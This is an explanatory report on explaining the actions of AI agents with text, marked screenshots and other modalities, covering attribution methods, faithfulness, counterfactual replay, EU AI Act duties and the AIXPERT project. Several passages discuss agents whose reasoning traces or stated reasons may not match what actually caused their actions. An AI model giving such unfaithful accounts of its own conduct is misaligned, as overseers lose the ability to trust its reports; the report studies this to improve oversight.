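# Multimodal explanations for agentic AI systems

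## What it means to explain an agent's action

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps. At each step it takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, a screen or a robot body, and takes in the result. A multimodal explanation of an agent explains one of its actions, or a whole attempt at a task, using more than one form of information, such as a sentence together with a marked screenshot. Such explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), research that tries to give people usable reasons for what AI systems output. Researchers designed most XAI methods for systems that take one input and return one answer. An agent that books a flight or edits a codebase takes many steps, and the reason for any one of them may be something that happened several steps earlier.

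Today's agents usually have a large language model at their centre, but the model is only one part of the agent. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the agent's reasoning engine, surrounded by memory, tools and a loop that feeds results back in. It keeps the term "agentic system" for several agents working together. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), applies "agentic AI" more widely, to any language-model system that works over multiple steps with a persistent state and access to tools or an environment. The wider usage suits this report because even a single agent is hard to explain.

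A *run* is one attempt at a task (many papers call it a trajectory). The *record*, or execution trace, is whatever the software stored of that run, such as messages, tool calls and their results, screenshots, sensor data and timestamps. The record can be incomplete. For example, it might include the text of a web page but not the screenshot that the model also received, so nobody could later check whether something in the image affected the agent's action.

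### From a single prediction to a run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference between a conventional model and an agent in symbols. A conventional model computes

y = f(x)

where x is one input, say the text of a job posting, f is a fixed mapping, and y is one output, say the label "IT job". To explain y is to find out which parts of x pushed the model towards it. Models with loops inside them fall under the same description, as long as people judge them only by the single prediction at the end.

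An agent produces a sequence instead:

(s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes (a tool call counts as an action) and oₜ is the observation that comes back. Raza and colleagues write the loop that generates such a sequence in two parts:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)  and  sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The first part means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution π that depends on the current state, so the same state can lead to different actions on different attempts. The second means that the action and the observation both become part of the next state. If the agent misreads a date in o₀, the error can therefore persist through s₁, s₂ and s₃ before it causes visible damage, and an explanation of a₃ based only on the latest observation will omit it.

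Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that an explanation of an agent has to cover the whole run rather than one decision, because success and failure are properties of the run. They also conclude that the evidence changes from input features to tool calls, state updates, retrieved documents and feedback from the environment. Developers ask why the agent picked a tool, abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from an error. People who receive the result have somewhat different questions. According to Raza and colleagues, they ask why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them.

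### An invented example: three fares

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent for a refundable ticket under $400 with the earliest possible arrival. The agent opens a results page and receives a screenshot and the page text.

| Fare | Price | Refundable | Arrival | "Recommended" badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $310 | No | 10:05 | No |
| B | $365 | Yes | 12:40 | No |
| C | $390 | Yes | 11:15 | Yes, in the screenshot only |

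The agent clicks C and writes that it chose the earliest refundable fare under $400.

In the notation above, s₀ holds the user's request, a₀ opens the page, o₀ is the screenshot with the text, and a₁ is the click. The click is correct. Fare A arrives first but fails the refund condition. Of the two remaining fares, C arrives 85 minutes before B. The stated reason is also sensible.

An agent that compared the three fares against the request would click C, but so would one that simply chose the option with the coloured badge. The agent could also have ruled out A on the refund condition and then chosen C over B because of the badge. All three processes produce the same click, and the agent could give the same explanation afterwards. Telling them apart would require restarting the agent from the same step with the page altered, for instance with the badge on B (a *counterfactual replay*). Without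 such a test, it remains unclear whether the stated reason caused the click.

### Evidence about an action, and what "faithful" means

One family of methods, called *attribution* methods, scores how much each part of an input influenced an output. SHAP, among the most widely used, divides the credit for a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model around one prediction, then uses the simple model to estimate each feature's influence. If the input is an image, the scores can be overlaid on it as colour to make a *heat map*, or saliency map. A bright patch over the badge in a heat map of the fare page would be a reason to suspect that the badge influenced the agent, but it would not be proof.

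Attribution methods can also score parts other than words or pixels. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores an agent's tools. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools, compares the responses, and gives each tool a share of the credit. Because n tools have 2ⁿ subsets, it samples them. TokenSHAP and PixelSHAP do the same for pieces of text and regions of an image. The choice of unit determines what an attribution can reveal. If one browser tool had delivered both the screenshot and the page text in the fare example, a high score for that tool would not answer the question about the badge.

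Another kind of evidence is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before or between its actions. The fare agent's trace might contain a comparison of arrival times, which would seem to strongly support its stated reason. Chaduvula and colleagues regard such traces as necessary but insufficient. A trace is a self-report and can differ from what drove the behaviour, particularly when tool results or memory updates have more influence on later decisions. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the tool call, the tool's output and the state update that followed, and flagging every mismatch.

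An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. Whether it is *faithful* is a separate matter, and the literature uses that word for two different relations. Raza and colleagues define faithfulness as reflecting the system's actual computation and decision path, in contrast to "an appealing post-hoc narrative". Yet the formula they offer for a research agent that cites documents measures something weaker:

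faithfulness = |cited ∩ retrieved| / max(1, |cited|)

This score is the share of cited documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that retrieves five documents and cites two scores 1, even if it chose its answer before searching. The formula also compares only document identifiers, so a citation counts even when the retrieved document does not support the sentence that cites it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), which proposes written explanations for end users, likewise judges faithfulness against the execution trace.

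An explanation is *faithful to the record* if the stored record of the run supports every claim in it. It is *faithful to the cause* if it names the factors that actually produced the action. The fare agent's sentence does well on the first criterion, since the price, the refund condition and the arrival times are all in the page text, but nobody can yet say whether it meets the second. The opposite combination can also occur. "It clicked C because C had a coloured badge" might be the true cause, and a user might still reject it as too silly a reason for a capable system.

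### Two senses of "multimodal explanation"

A *modality* is a form in which information enters or leaves a system, such as text, image, sound or motion. A "multimodal explanation" can be an explanation *of* a system that takes in several modalities or an explanation given *in* several modalities, and neither implies the other. The fare agent reads text and an image but explains itself in one plain sentence. To illustrate how a text-only classifier sorts job postings, Chaduvula and colleagues colour the words of a posting orange or blue and plot the average effect of each word.

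An explanation of a multimodal system has to start with the input the model received. In *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) define a multimodal agent as one whose core model perceives, reasons and plans across several modalities at once. They contrast it with agents whose core model handles only text and which need a tool to turn images into words, a step that loses information. If the fare agent worked this way, and the tool returned fares and times without mentioning a badge, the badge could not have caused the click. If the model processed the raw screenshot, the badge was part of its input and may have caused the click. The same click on the same page can therefore need different explanations, depending on how the agent processes images.

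Raza and colleagues name three added difficulties with multimodal agents: grounding across modalities (tying a word to the right thing in an image), attribution, and consistency between the modalities and the action. Attribution is the pressing difficulty in the fare example because the text and the image overlap almost entirely, differing only on the item under suspicion.

Both senses of "multimodal explanation" apply to agents that operate screens. The colour, size and position of items on a page can affect what these agents do, and some of that information never appears in the page text. The person who wants the explanation often needs to see the page too, since "the agent clicked the third button" means little without a picture of which button. With robots, movement and timing also matter. If a robot arm stopped short of a cup, the reason might lie in a camera frame, a force reading or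 the half second between the two, and a still image with a caption may not be enough to convey it. Chaduvula and colleagues did not experiment with robots, and they warn that their findings may not hold for agents with bodies.

### Explaining an agent, or using one to explain

The term "agentic XAI" often refers to using an agent to explain another model, rather than explaining the agent's own actions. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a language-model agent started from a SHAP analysis of rice yields in 28 Japanese fields and revised the explanation over 11 rounds. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language-model judges scored every round. Quality peaked and then fell, so the study recommends stopping early. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) similarly uses agents to turn numerical SHAP output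 into readable prose.

These agents still explain a single prediction, y = f(x), from one set of features. Faithfulness is also a concern for the prose, which can misrepresent the scores it is meant to convey. The seven criteria in the rice study included clarity, practicality and credibility as crop science, but none covered whether the text still matched the yield model.

The term "Agentic-XAI" has no settled meaning. Chaduvula and colleagues use it for the analysis of agents' own runs, while the rice study uses it for explanations that agents produce. The two activities overlap in Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-5 reads the records of other models' runs and marks where each went wrong. They concede that using a model as a judge introduces subjectivity, so its verdicts also need checking.

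### Where the work stands

Several publications from 2026 call for explanations of whole runs. Zhu and colleagues want interpretability built in at every stage, from forming a goal through interacting with the environment to evaluating the outcome. Raza and colleagues reviewed literature from 2017 to 2025 and found that existing methods work well for perception but have significant gaps for tool use, memory and, above all, groups of agents. They propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that would accompany each outcome and contain a summary of the plan, the tool calls with their results, references to the evidence, any safety rules the run triggered, and a signed timestamp. Their survey contains no new experiments. Chaduvula and colleagues ran experiments on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks, and found that attribution could summarise many runs but did not reliably locate the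 fault in a particular one.

The agreement among these three papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three have authors at the Vector Institute in Toronto and two share several authors.

The Vector Institute is also a partner in AIXPERT, the EU-funded project closest to the subject. ILSP, the Greek institute that coordinates the project, gives its dates as 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2028 on its *AIXPERT* page. According to the University of Groningen's *AIXPERT* page, the ATHENA research centre in Greece leads 17 partners from ten countries, on a budget of about 7.9 million euros. The Vector Institute's *About AIXPERT* lists universities, a hospital, Philips and the robot maker Furhat among the partners.

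AIXPERT's official description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, outlines a platform of agents that can wrap around other AI models of any architecture and explain them. One layer of the platform handles the agents and their links to outside knowledge, another handles dialogue with users and between agents, and the lowest provides "explainable multimodal foundation models". AIXPERT therefore fits both sides of the distinction above, because its agents are meant to explain other models and the systems it aims to make explainable include groups of agents.

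AIXPERT's public output so far is mostly groundwork. CORDIS's *An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable* lists a report on existing explainability methods, an analysis of user requirements with plans for the pilots, and a design handbook. The Vector Institute's *AI Fairness Data Generation and Question Answering System* also lists a released pipeline that generates text, images and video for studying bias, along with papers on fairness and on risk in agent systems. The study by Chaduvula and colleagues, which AIXPERT helped to fund, comes closest to explaining an agent's run, but it works from execution logs and has no visual component. Trials are planned in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries. In June 2026, *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI*, from the EU agency HaDEA,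 still described them as upcoming.

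## Deciding when an explanation needs more than one modality

The form of an explanation should depend on the question and what the person asking already knows. If the user in the fare example asks why the agent clicked C, one sentence about the refund condition and the arrival time is enough, provided it is true. If the user asks why the agent did not pick B, the answer has to compare two fares, which a small table does better than a paragraph.

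To find where a run went wrong, a developer investigating a wrong booking needs the order of events, including which page the agent opened, what came back, and at which step a misread date entered the agent's state. An auditor, who checks a system on behalf of its owner or a regulator, may care less about a single click than about whether badges influence the agent across hundreds of runs. A marked screenshot can give an example of that influence, but it can't establish that the pattern holds across runs.

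Some people are affected by an agent's decision without having chosen to use the agent. If a company's agent screens job applications, a rejected applicant wants to know what the result means for them and whether they can contest it. A screenshot of recruitment software they have never seen probably will not help.

### What users of agents need to know

In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a position paper with no new experiment, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that as agents do more on their own, users need less routine back-and-forth but more explanation. They ask for explanations of the action process, uncertainty and coordination.

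An action-process explanation covers how the agent interpreted the goal, which steps it took and which tools it used. Jang and Sundar want the user to get some of this before the run starts. For example, the fare agent could say that it takes "earliest" to mean earliest arrival rather than earliest departure, so the user could correct it before any money is spent. An uncertainty explanation covers what the agent assumed or did not know, such as that it never checked whether a refund carries a fee. This helps the user decide what to double-check during or after the run.

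Coordination explanations matter when several agents share the work. They cover how the agents divided the task, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements. Without this information, users may take agreement among agents as a sign of accuracy (the "consensus heuristic"), even when every agent relied on the same faulty source.

Only part of the explanation needs a picture. Jang and Sundar recommend visualisation and role labels for the action process, where the user has many steps to follow. If the agent did not check a refund fee, it has to say so in words, because there is nothing on the screen to point at.

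### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some explanations a legal duty, but neither its article on the right to explanation (Article 86) nor its article on human oversight (Article 14) prescribes a modality. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system from most of the categories in the Act's Annex III. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, which gives priority to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to a legal opinion from AlgoSoc. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, adds in *Consumers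 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. Under Article 14, as described on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed these oversight rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026 given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. However, it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before December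 2027.

### Detail that words lose

The main arguments for multimodal explanations are that words lose spatial and perceptual detail, that pictures cannot express rules, goals or rejected alternatives, and that some actions depend on a combination of modalities, which an explanation of only one modality would not show.

A written explanation can be true and still leave out visual detail that an image would show. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that answers a question about a photograph, writes a reason and marks the region that supports it. Asked whether a man was leaning forward, the model wrote "because he is riding a wave", which is true but doesn't describe his posture. Park and colleagues judged that the marked region conveyed the lean far better. They also tried to leave out questions such as the colour of a banana, because people find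 it hard to justify a colour except by repeating it.

Agents can lose information in the same way. Mokaria and colleagues report that agents that combine modalities directly generally outperform agents that first convert everything into language. They measured task performance and did not test explanations. Still, if a verbal description of a screen leaves out something the agent needed, a verbal explanation could easily leave it out too.

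The argument for adding an image is weaker for screens than for photographs, because most things on a screen already have a name. "The fare with the coloured badge" is enough to identify fare C. Verbal descriptions work less well when names repeat or do not exist. If every fare has its own "Select" button and the agent clicked the wrong one because two rows were close together, a marked screenshot is easier to follow than a sentence describing the mistake.

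### What pictures cannot state

Park and colleagues found the reverse problem when a model was asked whether a scene was cloudy. The model marked patches of sky, but these did not show whether the scene was cloudy, since people look at the sky both to find clouds and to rule them out. Its written explanation resolved the ambiguity by mentioning a clear blue sky.

Rules are just as hard to point at in an image. Another question in the study asked whether the people in a photograph could arrest someone, and a human annotator answered that they could because they were Vancouver police. Marking a region of the photograph can show the police banner on a motorcycle, but it can't show that police officers have the power to arrest people.

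The same difficulty arises in explaining how the fare agent handled fare A, which is non-refundable. A heat map with a bright patch over A's "No" would suggest that the agent read the word, but it would not show whether the agent ruled A out because of it, or that the user had asked for a refundable ticket.

A designer could cross out A on the screenshot and write "not refundable" next to it, but that would work only because the picture now contains words. The argument therefore counts much more against heat maps on their own than against annotated diagrams, which already combine two modalities.

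### An early model that writes and points

Park and colleagues collected two datasets to train and test their model. VQA-X contains 41,817 written explanations for 32,886 question-and-answer pairs about photographs. ACT-X contains 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs of people engaged in 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn. Annotators also drew 6,000 outlines per dataset around the regions that best justified the answers, for checking which regions the model highlighted.

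The model works in two stages. An answering stage takes the photograph and the question and picks an answer. An explaining stage takes the photograph, the question and that answer, and gives each cell i of a 14 × 14 grid over the photograph a raw score rᵢ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

Displayed as colour, these weights are the heat map that the reader sees. The model also uses them to average the image features fᵢ, which are the numbers that summarise each cell:

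v = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ

The model combines v with the question and the answer and writes the sentence one word at a time. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the sentence. The model learned where to point only from the written reasons, because giving more weight to useful regions helped it write sentences closer to the human ones.

The model wrote better reasons when it could also point. Judges rated 45.1% of its reasons on VQA-X as at least as good as the human-written ones, compared with 40.1% for a version that could not point. On ACT-X, the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%.

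Park and colleagues also asked people to predict whether the model had answered correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the question and the correct answer but not the model's answer. The model was right in half the cases, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Explanation shown | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a version that could not point | 61.5% | 76.5% |
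| Text and pointing, trained on ordinary image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text and pointing, trained on reasons | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full model did best on both datasets, but the table does not isolate the value of the picture. The text-only explanations came from a version that also wrote worse sentences, which may account for some of the difference. People could also succeed at this task without learning anything about why the model was wrong. In one case, the model mislabelled a scene as vacuuming, marked an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a matching reason. Anyone who read that reason and knew the correct activity could tell that the model was wrong.

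The human-written reasons limit what the explanations can show about the model. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a shorter version of the study, annotators received a photograph, a question and its answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". They were justifying an answer without knowing how the model reached it, so their reasons are good evidence of what people find plausible but cannot show which factors caused the model's answer.

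Park and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model attends to different regions when answering and when explaining. Each stage has its own heat map. The researchers compared both maps with the human outlines using rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation. On ACT-X, the explanation's map scored 0.39 and the answering stage's map 0.01. On VQA-X, the scores were 0.34 and 0.22. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version that displayed both maps, noted that the model need not attend to the same evidence when deciding and when justifying.

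An agent trained in this way would have the same weakness. Given enough human-written reasons for clicks, it would learn to write that C was the earliest refundable fare under $400 and to mark the arrival time, even if it had clicked C because of the badge.

### Causes that combine modalities

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on single-modality methods to explain multimodal models. Most existing methods score the parts of one modality at a time, but a multimodal model may use the text to decide what matters in the image, or ignore the image altogether. A heat map next to a list of highlighted words can look the same in either case.

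Agarwal's main example is a hypothetical system that receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and diagnoses pneumonia, although the clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. One method explains the image with a heat map over the lungs and another highlights symptoms in the notes, so the clinician concludes that the system used both. Analyzing the two inputs together shows that the diagnosis was based on the words "common cold" and that the X-ray played no part. Agarwal supports the example with a review of radiology software, which found that some systems predict disease from standard phrases in reports without meaningfully assessing the image.

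In another of Agarwal's examples, a system that judges a speaker's mood classifies a remark as negative because of its sarcastic tone. An explanation based on the transcript would highlight the positive words and omit the tone.

Agarwal counts Park and colleagues' model among approaches that are only "seemingly multimodal". This is partly fair, because the model never measures how much its answer depended on the photograph. But its heat map depends on the question and the answer as well as the photograph, so the explanation is more than two separate analyses side by side.

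A variation on the fare example shows what a separate analysis misses. Suppose the user adds an instruction to skip any fare that the site promotes. Only the screenshot shows the "Recommended" badge on C, and the agent now clicks B. A developer restarts the agent with the instruction and the badge each present or absent:

| | Badge on C | No badge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to skip promoted fares | Clicks B | Clicks C |
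| No such instruction | Clicks C | Clicks C |

Let f be 1 if the agent clicks B and 0 if it does not. The first number in the brackets says whether the instruction is present, and the second says whether the badge is. The interaction between them is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

If the instruction and the badge had separate, additive effects, the result would be 0. Here, neither has an effect without the other. Highlighting both would be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake them for two independent reasons.

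Overlapping causes create a different problem. In the original example, the fare comparison and the badge both favour C. If either is enough to produce the click, removing only the badge or only the fare details won't change the result. Someone who tests by removing one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Agarwal's two demonstrations on real models are less directly relevant. One applies the logit lens, a technique that reads off which word a language model would predict at each of its layers, to a model that takes in both text and a network of linked research papers. The predictions for text changed from layer to layer, while those for the network barely moved. This shows that a tool made for text can be uninformative about other inputs. The other demonstration slightly alters a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. The model's caption stayed the same, but the concepts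 that supposedly explained it changed, with "memes" now ranking above "puppy". That is a problem with the stability of one method on one image. Neither demonstration measures an interaction between modalities. (Agarwal also proposes three criteria for judging multimodal explanations, concerning each modality's influence, faithfulness and stability.)

The argument convincingly shows that anyone investigating a multimodal agent has to test the modalities together, but it does not follow that the finished explanation needs several modalities. One sentence can describe the whole interaction, as in "I chose B because you asked me to skip promoted fares and C has a 'Recommended' badge", and Agarwal suggests sentences of this kind. A marked screenshot is still worth adding because it lets the user check that the badge was there.

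### Reasons to use fewer modalities

An explanation may need only text if the agent works only through text interfaces. If the agent queries an airline's database and receives text, the colours and layout of the airline's website can't have influenced it, and a screenshot of the site would show something the agent never received. A timeline can still help people follow a long run, but it depicts the record of the run, not the agent's input. If a text-based agent relies on a tool that describes images, the explanation should quote the description. The original image is useful if someone suspects that the tool described it wrongly.

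Every addition also takes up the reader's attention. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode shows its steps in real time, but more of them than users can review, which may make them less inclined to supervise it. They propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when. The evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment they cite, people who could adjust the tone and length of a chatbot's answers felt more in control. Choice also has a drawback, because a user who does not suspect that a badge influenced the agent will not ask to see the screenshot. If a replay has shown that something visual changed the agent's action, the system should show the screenshot automatically.

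The objection about trust is harder to answer. A heat map over the lungs could reassure a clinician that the system had examined an X-ray it ignored. Jang and Sundar cite research in which laypeople failed to notice a visibly skewed bias even with a clear visual explanation. Pictures do not always mislead, since participants in Park and colleagues' study became better at judging whether the model was right. But they were judging answers about photographs, and may have needed only to read off the model's answer. Studies with users of the agent in question would be better evidence. Until those exist, a caption can limit misplaced trust by stating what the picture establishes, such as "The agent received this badge as part of its input". Only a replay can justify the much stronger claim that "the agent clicked here because of this badge".

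### Choosing by type of cause

The pairings below follow from these arguments and examples. They are starting points for design, and most of the evidence for them comes from photographs rather than agents.

| Type of cause | Main form | What to add, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or goal, such as "refundable only" | Text | A quotation of the user's instruction |
| A rejected alternative, such as fare A | Text or a small comparison table | A marked screenshot if the options are hard to tell apart by name |
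| Something missing, such as a fee the page did not mention | Text | The full page, so that the reader can check |
| Position, colour or shape on a screen | Marked screenshot | A sentence naming the item and its effect |
| An instruction combined with something visible | One sentence naming both | A marked screenshot, linked to the relevant words |
| An error at an earlier step | Timeline | A sentence on the step where the error entered |
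| A result from a text-only tool | Text | A quotation of the tool's output, with no heat map |
| Tone of voice or another sound | Audio clip | The transcript, with a note on what it leaves out |
| Movement, force or timing in a robot | Video aligned with sensor readings | A sentence identifying the decisive moment |
| Not yet known | Text stating that the cause is unknown | The candidate causes, and a replay to test them |

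## What existing explanation methods show and what they miss

Finding out what caused an agent's action comes before choosing a form for the explanation. Researchers have several families of methods for finding the cause, and the table shows what each could contribute in the fare example.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A question it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An input divided into parts, and the model's outputs or gradients | A score for each part | Which parts of the page and the request made the click on C more likely? |
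| Attention analysis | Attention weights from inside the model | The weight between each pair of tokens | Where could the model have drawn information from as it wrote the click? |
| Concept probes | Internal activations, and labelled examples of a concept | A measure of how well the activations reveal the concept | Did the model register C as promoted? |
| Circuit analysis | Weights and activations | A map of the internal parts behind one output | How did the model compare two arrival times? |
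| Counterfactuals | A run and a change to it | The action after the change | Would the agent have clicked C without the badge? |
| Analysis of the record | The stored run | Labels on steps or on the whole run | Where did the run depart from the request? |

### Scoring the parts of an input

LIME approximates a job-posting classifier with a linear model, which it fits by deleting random sets of words from a posting and recording how the output changes. Each word's coefficient in the model is its score.

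The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value. If an input has n parts, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the parts in S. The second bracket is how much the output changes when i is added to S. The fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders of adding the parts one at a time.

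Two of the fare cases show what this average hides. In the variation where the user asks the agent to skip promoted fares, the agent clicks B only if that instruction and the badge on C are both present. Whichever of the two comes second adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores ½. In the original example, the fare comparison and the badge may each be enough to produce the click on C. Now whichever comes first adds 1, and each again scores ½. Removing one part at a time from the full input, known as *leave-one-out*, separates the cases:

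| How two causes combine | Shapley scores | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Either is enough | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Each adds half, independently | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

A developer who suspects that two causes interact should therefore compute both kinds of score.

Gradient methods need access to the model's weights. They calculate how fast the output changes as each input value changes, and some multiply that rate by the value itself. One backward pass through the network scores every pixel in a screenshot, which takes far less computation than deleting regions one by one. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, such as making the badge slightly paler, and removing the badge altogether can have quite a different effect.

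### Scoring an agent's tools and modules

Horovicz's AgentSHAP, the tool-scoring method described earlier, treats the tools as the parts. The value v(S) is the similarity between the agent's answer with only the tools in S and its answer with all the tools. For eight tools, sampling reduces the number of agent runs from 256 to about 130. In one test on GPT-4o-mini, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, and the expected tool still scored highest for six of seven prompts.

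In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because AgentSHAP already calculates its scores by removing each tool and measuring the same similarity. It also ignores the order of tool calls and covers one prompt and response at a time, so it can't explain why the agent searched again after finding a suitable fare.

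Randomness further increases the number of runs needed. As *llmSHAP* (2025) notes, the Shapley value assumes that the same input always gives the same output, but people usually run language models with some deliberate randomness. Averaging five runs for each set of tools would increase the total from 130 runs to 650.

Zhu and colleagues object more fundamentally that SHAP cannot meaningfully assign credit among an agent's main modules, because the modules depend on one another. Shapley scores require a value for every subset of modules, but most subsets are undefined or fail trivially. Planning, for instance, has nothing to work on without perception.

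The formula still works if every failing subset gets a value of 0, but the result is useless because four indispensable modules would each score ¼ on every successful run, whatever the agent did. The objection is much weaker when the parts are tools, sentences or image regions, since an agent can often still act when one of those is missing.

### Scoring the steps of a run

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply attribution to the agent's own model. They divide a run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user message, a retrieved memory or a tool result. They then reveal the components in order and calculate how likely the model was to produce the action a at each point. The gain from component i is

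gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

A large positive gain means the action became much more likely when Cᵢ arrived. The method scores each sentence in the most important components by how far the action's probability falls without it and how well the sentence alone supports the action.

In one run, a financial assistant with a strong preference for frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user said they had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and used it to earn $800. A search for errors would probably have missed this, because nothing in the run had visibly failed.

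Five annotators marked the sentences that they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. In 94% of cases, all five had marked the sentence that the method ranked highest. This measures plausibility, since nobody knew the true causes. The study also covers only eight text-only runs by one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The method requires the probability of a specific action, which outsiders often cannot get from a commercial model. A gradient method that Qian and colleagues tried for comparison ran out of memory on the longer runs.

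A much larger test gave poorer results. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 text-only runs, each with one component labelled as the main cause of an action. They compared the gain method with leave-one-out on nearly all the runs. The figures show how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Type of action | Runs | Gain | Leave-one-out |
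|---|---|---|---|
| Task action, cause immediately before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Task action, cause further back | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The perfect scores mean little, because those runs had almost no other candidates. The second row is the most relevant to an agent that books flights. Leave-one-out, the better method overall, does about as well there as random guessing among eight candidates. A likely reason is that agents repeat the user's request in later messages and tool calls, so deleting the original changes little. This is the "either is enough" case from the earlier table, in which leave-one-out scores every cause at 0.

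The labels are also uncertain. A language model helped to produce them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations, so some low scores may reflect questionable labels. But this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since both methods did worse for all three types of action when the labelled cause was further back.

### Looking inside the model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. At each layer, *attention weights* determine how much each token draws on the others. In many models that read screenshots, some tokens represent patches of the image, so a researcher can check how much weight the badge received when the model generated its click. A high weight shows that information could have passed from the badge's tokens, but not that it affected the click, because later layers may not use it, and a token in a deep layer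 already contains information from many others.

Concept probes test whether an idea is present in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To look for promotion, a researcher would collect pages with and without promoted items, record the activations for each and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also works on the fare page, the model's activations contained the information that C was promoted, but the agent may not have used it. A method called TCAV also measures how sensitive the output is to shifting the activations in the concept's direction. Both methods can only find concepts that someone thought to look for.

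Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the parts of a model that work together to produce an output. They often confirm a circuit by switching parts off or swapping in activations from another input. This is the most direct way to study the model's computation, and it could reveal how the model compares arrival times. But much of an agent's run takes place outside the model, in a search engine, a memory store or the code that connects them. If a tool returned the wrong date, even a complete circuit diagram might show only that the model processed that date correctly.

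Zhu and colleagues accept that probes, gradients and some circuit-level tools work well on the part of an agent that perceives its surroundings, but they object to using such methods to explain the whole system.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For an agent, this means a counterfactual replay, in which the change might be to a web page, a tool result or a stored memory. Because the agent may act differently on each attempt, the developer has to estimate a difference between two probabilities:

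Δ = P(clicks C | badge) − P(clicks C | no badge)

With 20 restarts of each version, the standard error of this estimate can be as high as 16 percentage points, so an effect of 10 or even 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

A counterfactual shows the effect of a change, but not the process that produced the effect. It also covers only the changes someone tried. If the agent clicks C with and without the badge, the cause could be the fare comparison, C's position on the page, or something nobody varied.

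### Explaining an action by its purpose

Some questions about a run concern what came after an action. If a user asks why the agent opened the results page, a natural answer is that it needed to see the fares before choosing one. Attribution traces an action back to its inputs, so it does not give this kind of answer.

Research on planning addressed such questions long before language-model agents existed. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace this research to work on reusing and adapting plans, in which a plan often came with an explanation of why it was valid. One device, the *causal link*, connects an action to a later one that depends on its result. In the fare example, it would connect opening the page to clicking C, because the click requires a visible list of fares. Other methods explain a plan by comparing it with one the user expected,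 or by correcting the user's mistaken beliefs about the task.

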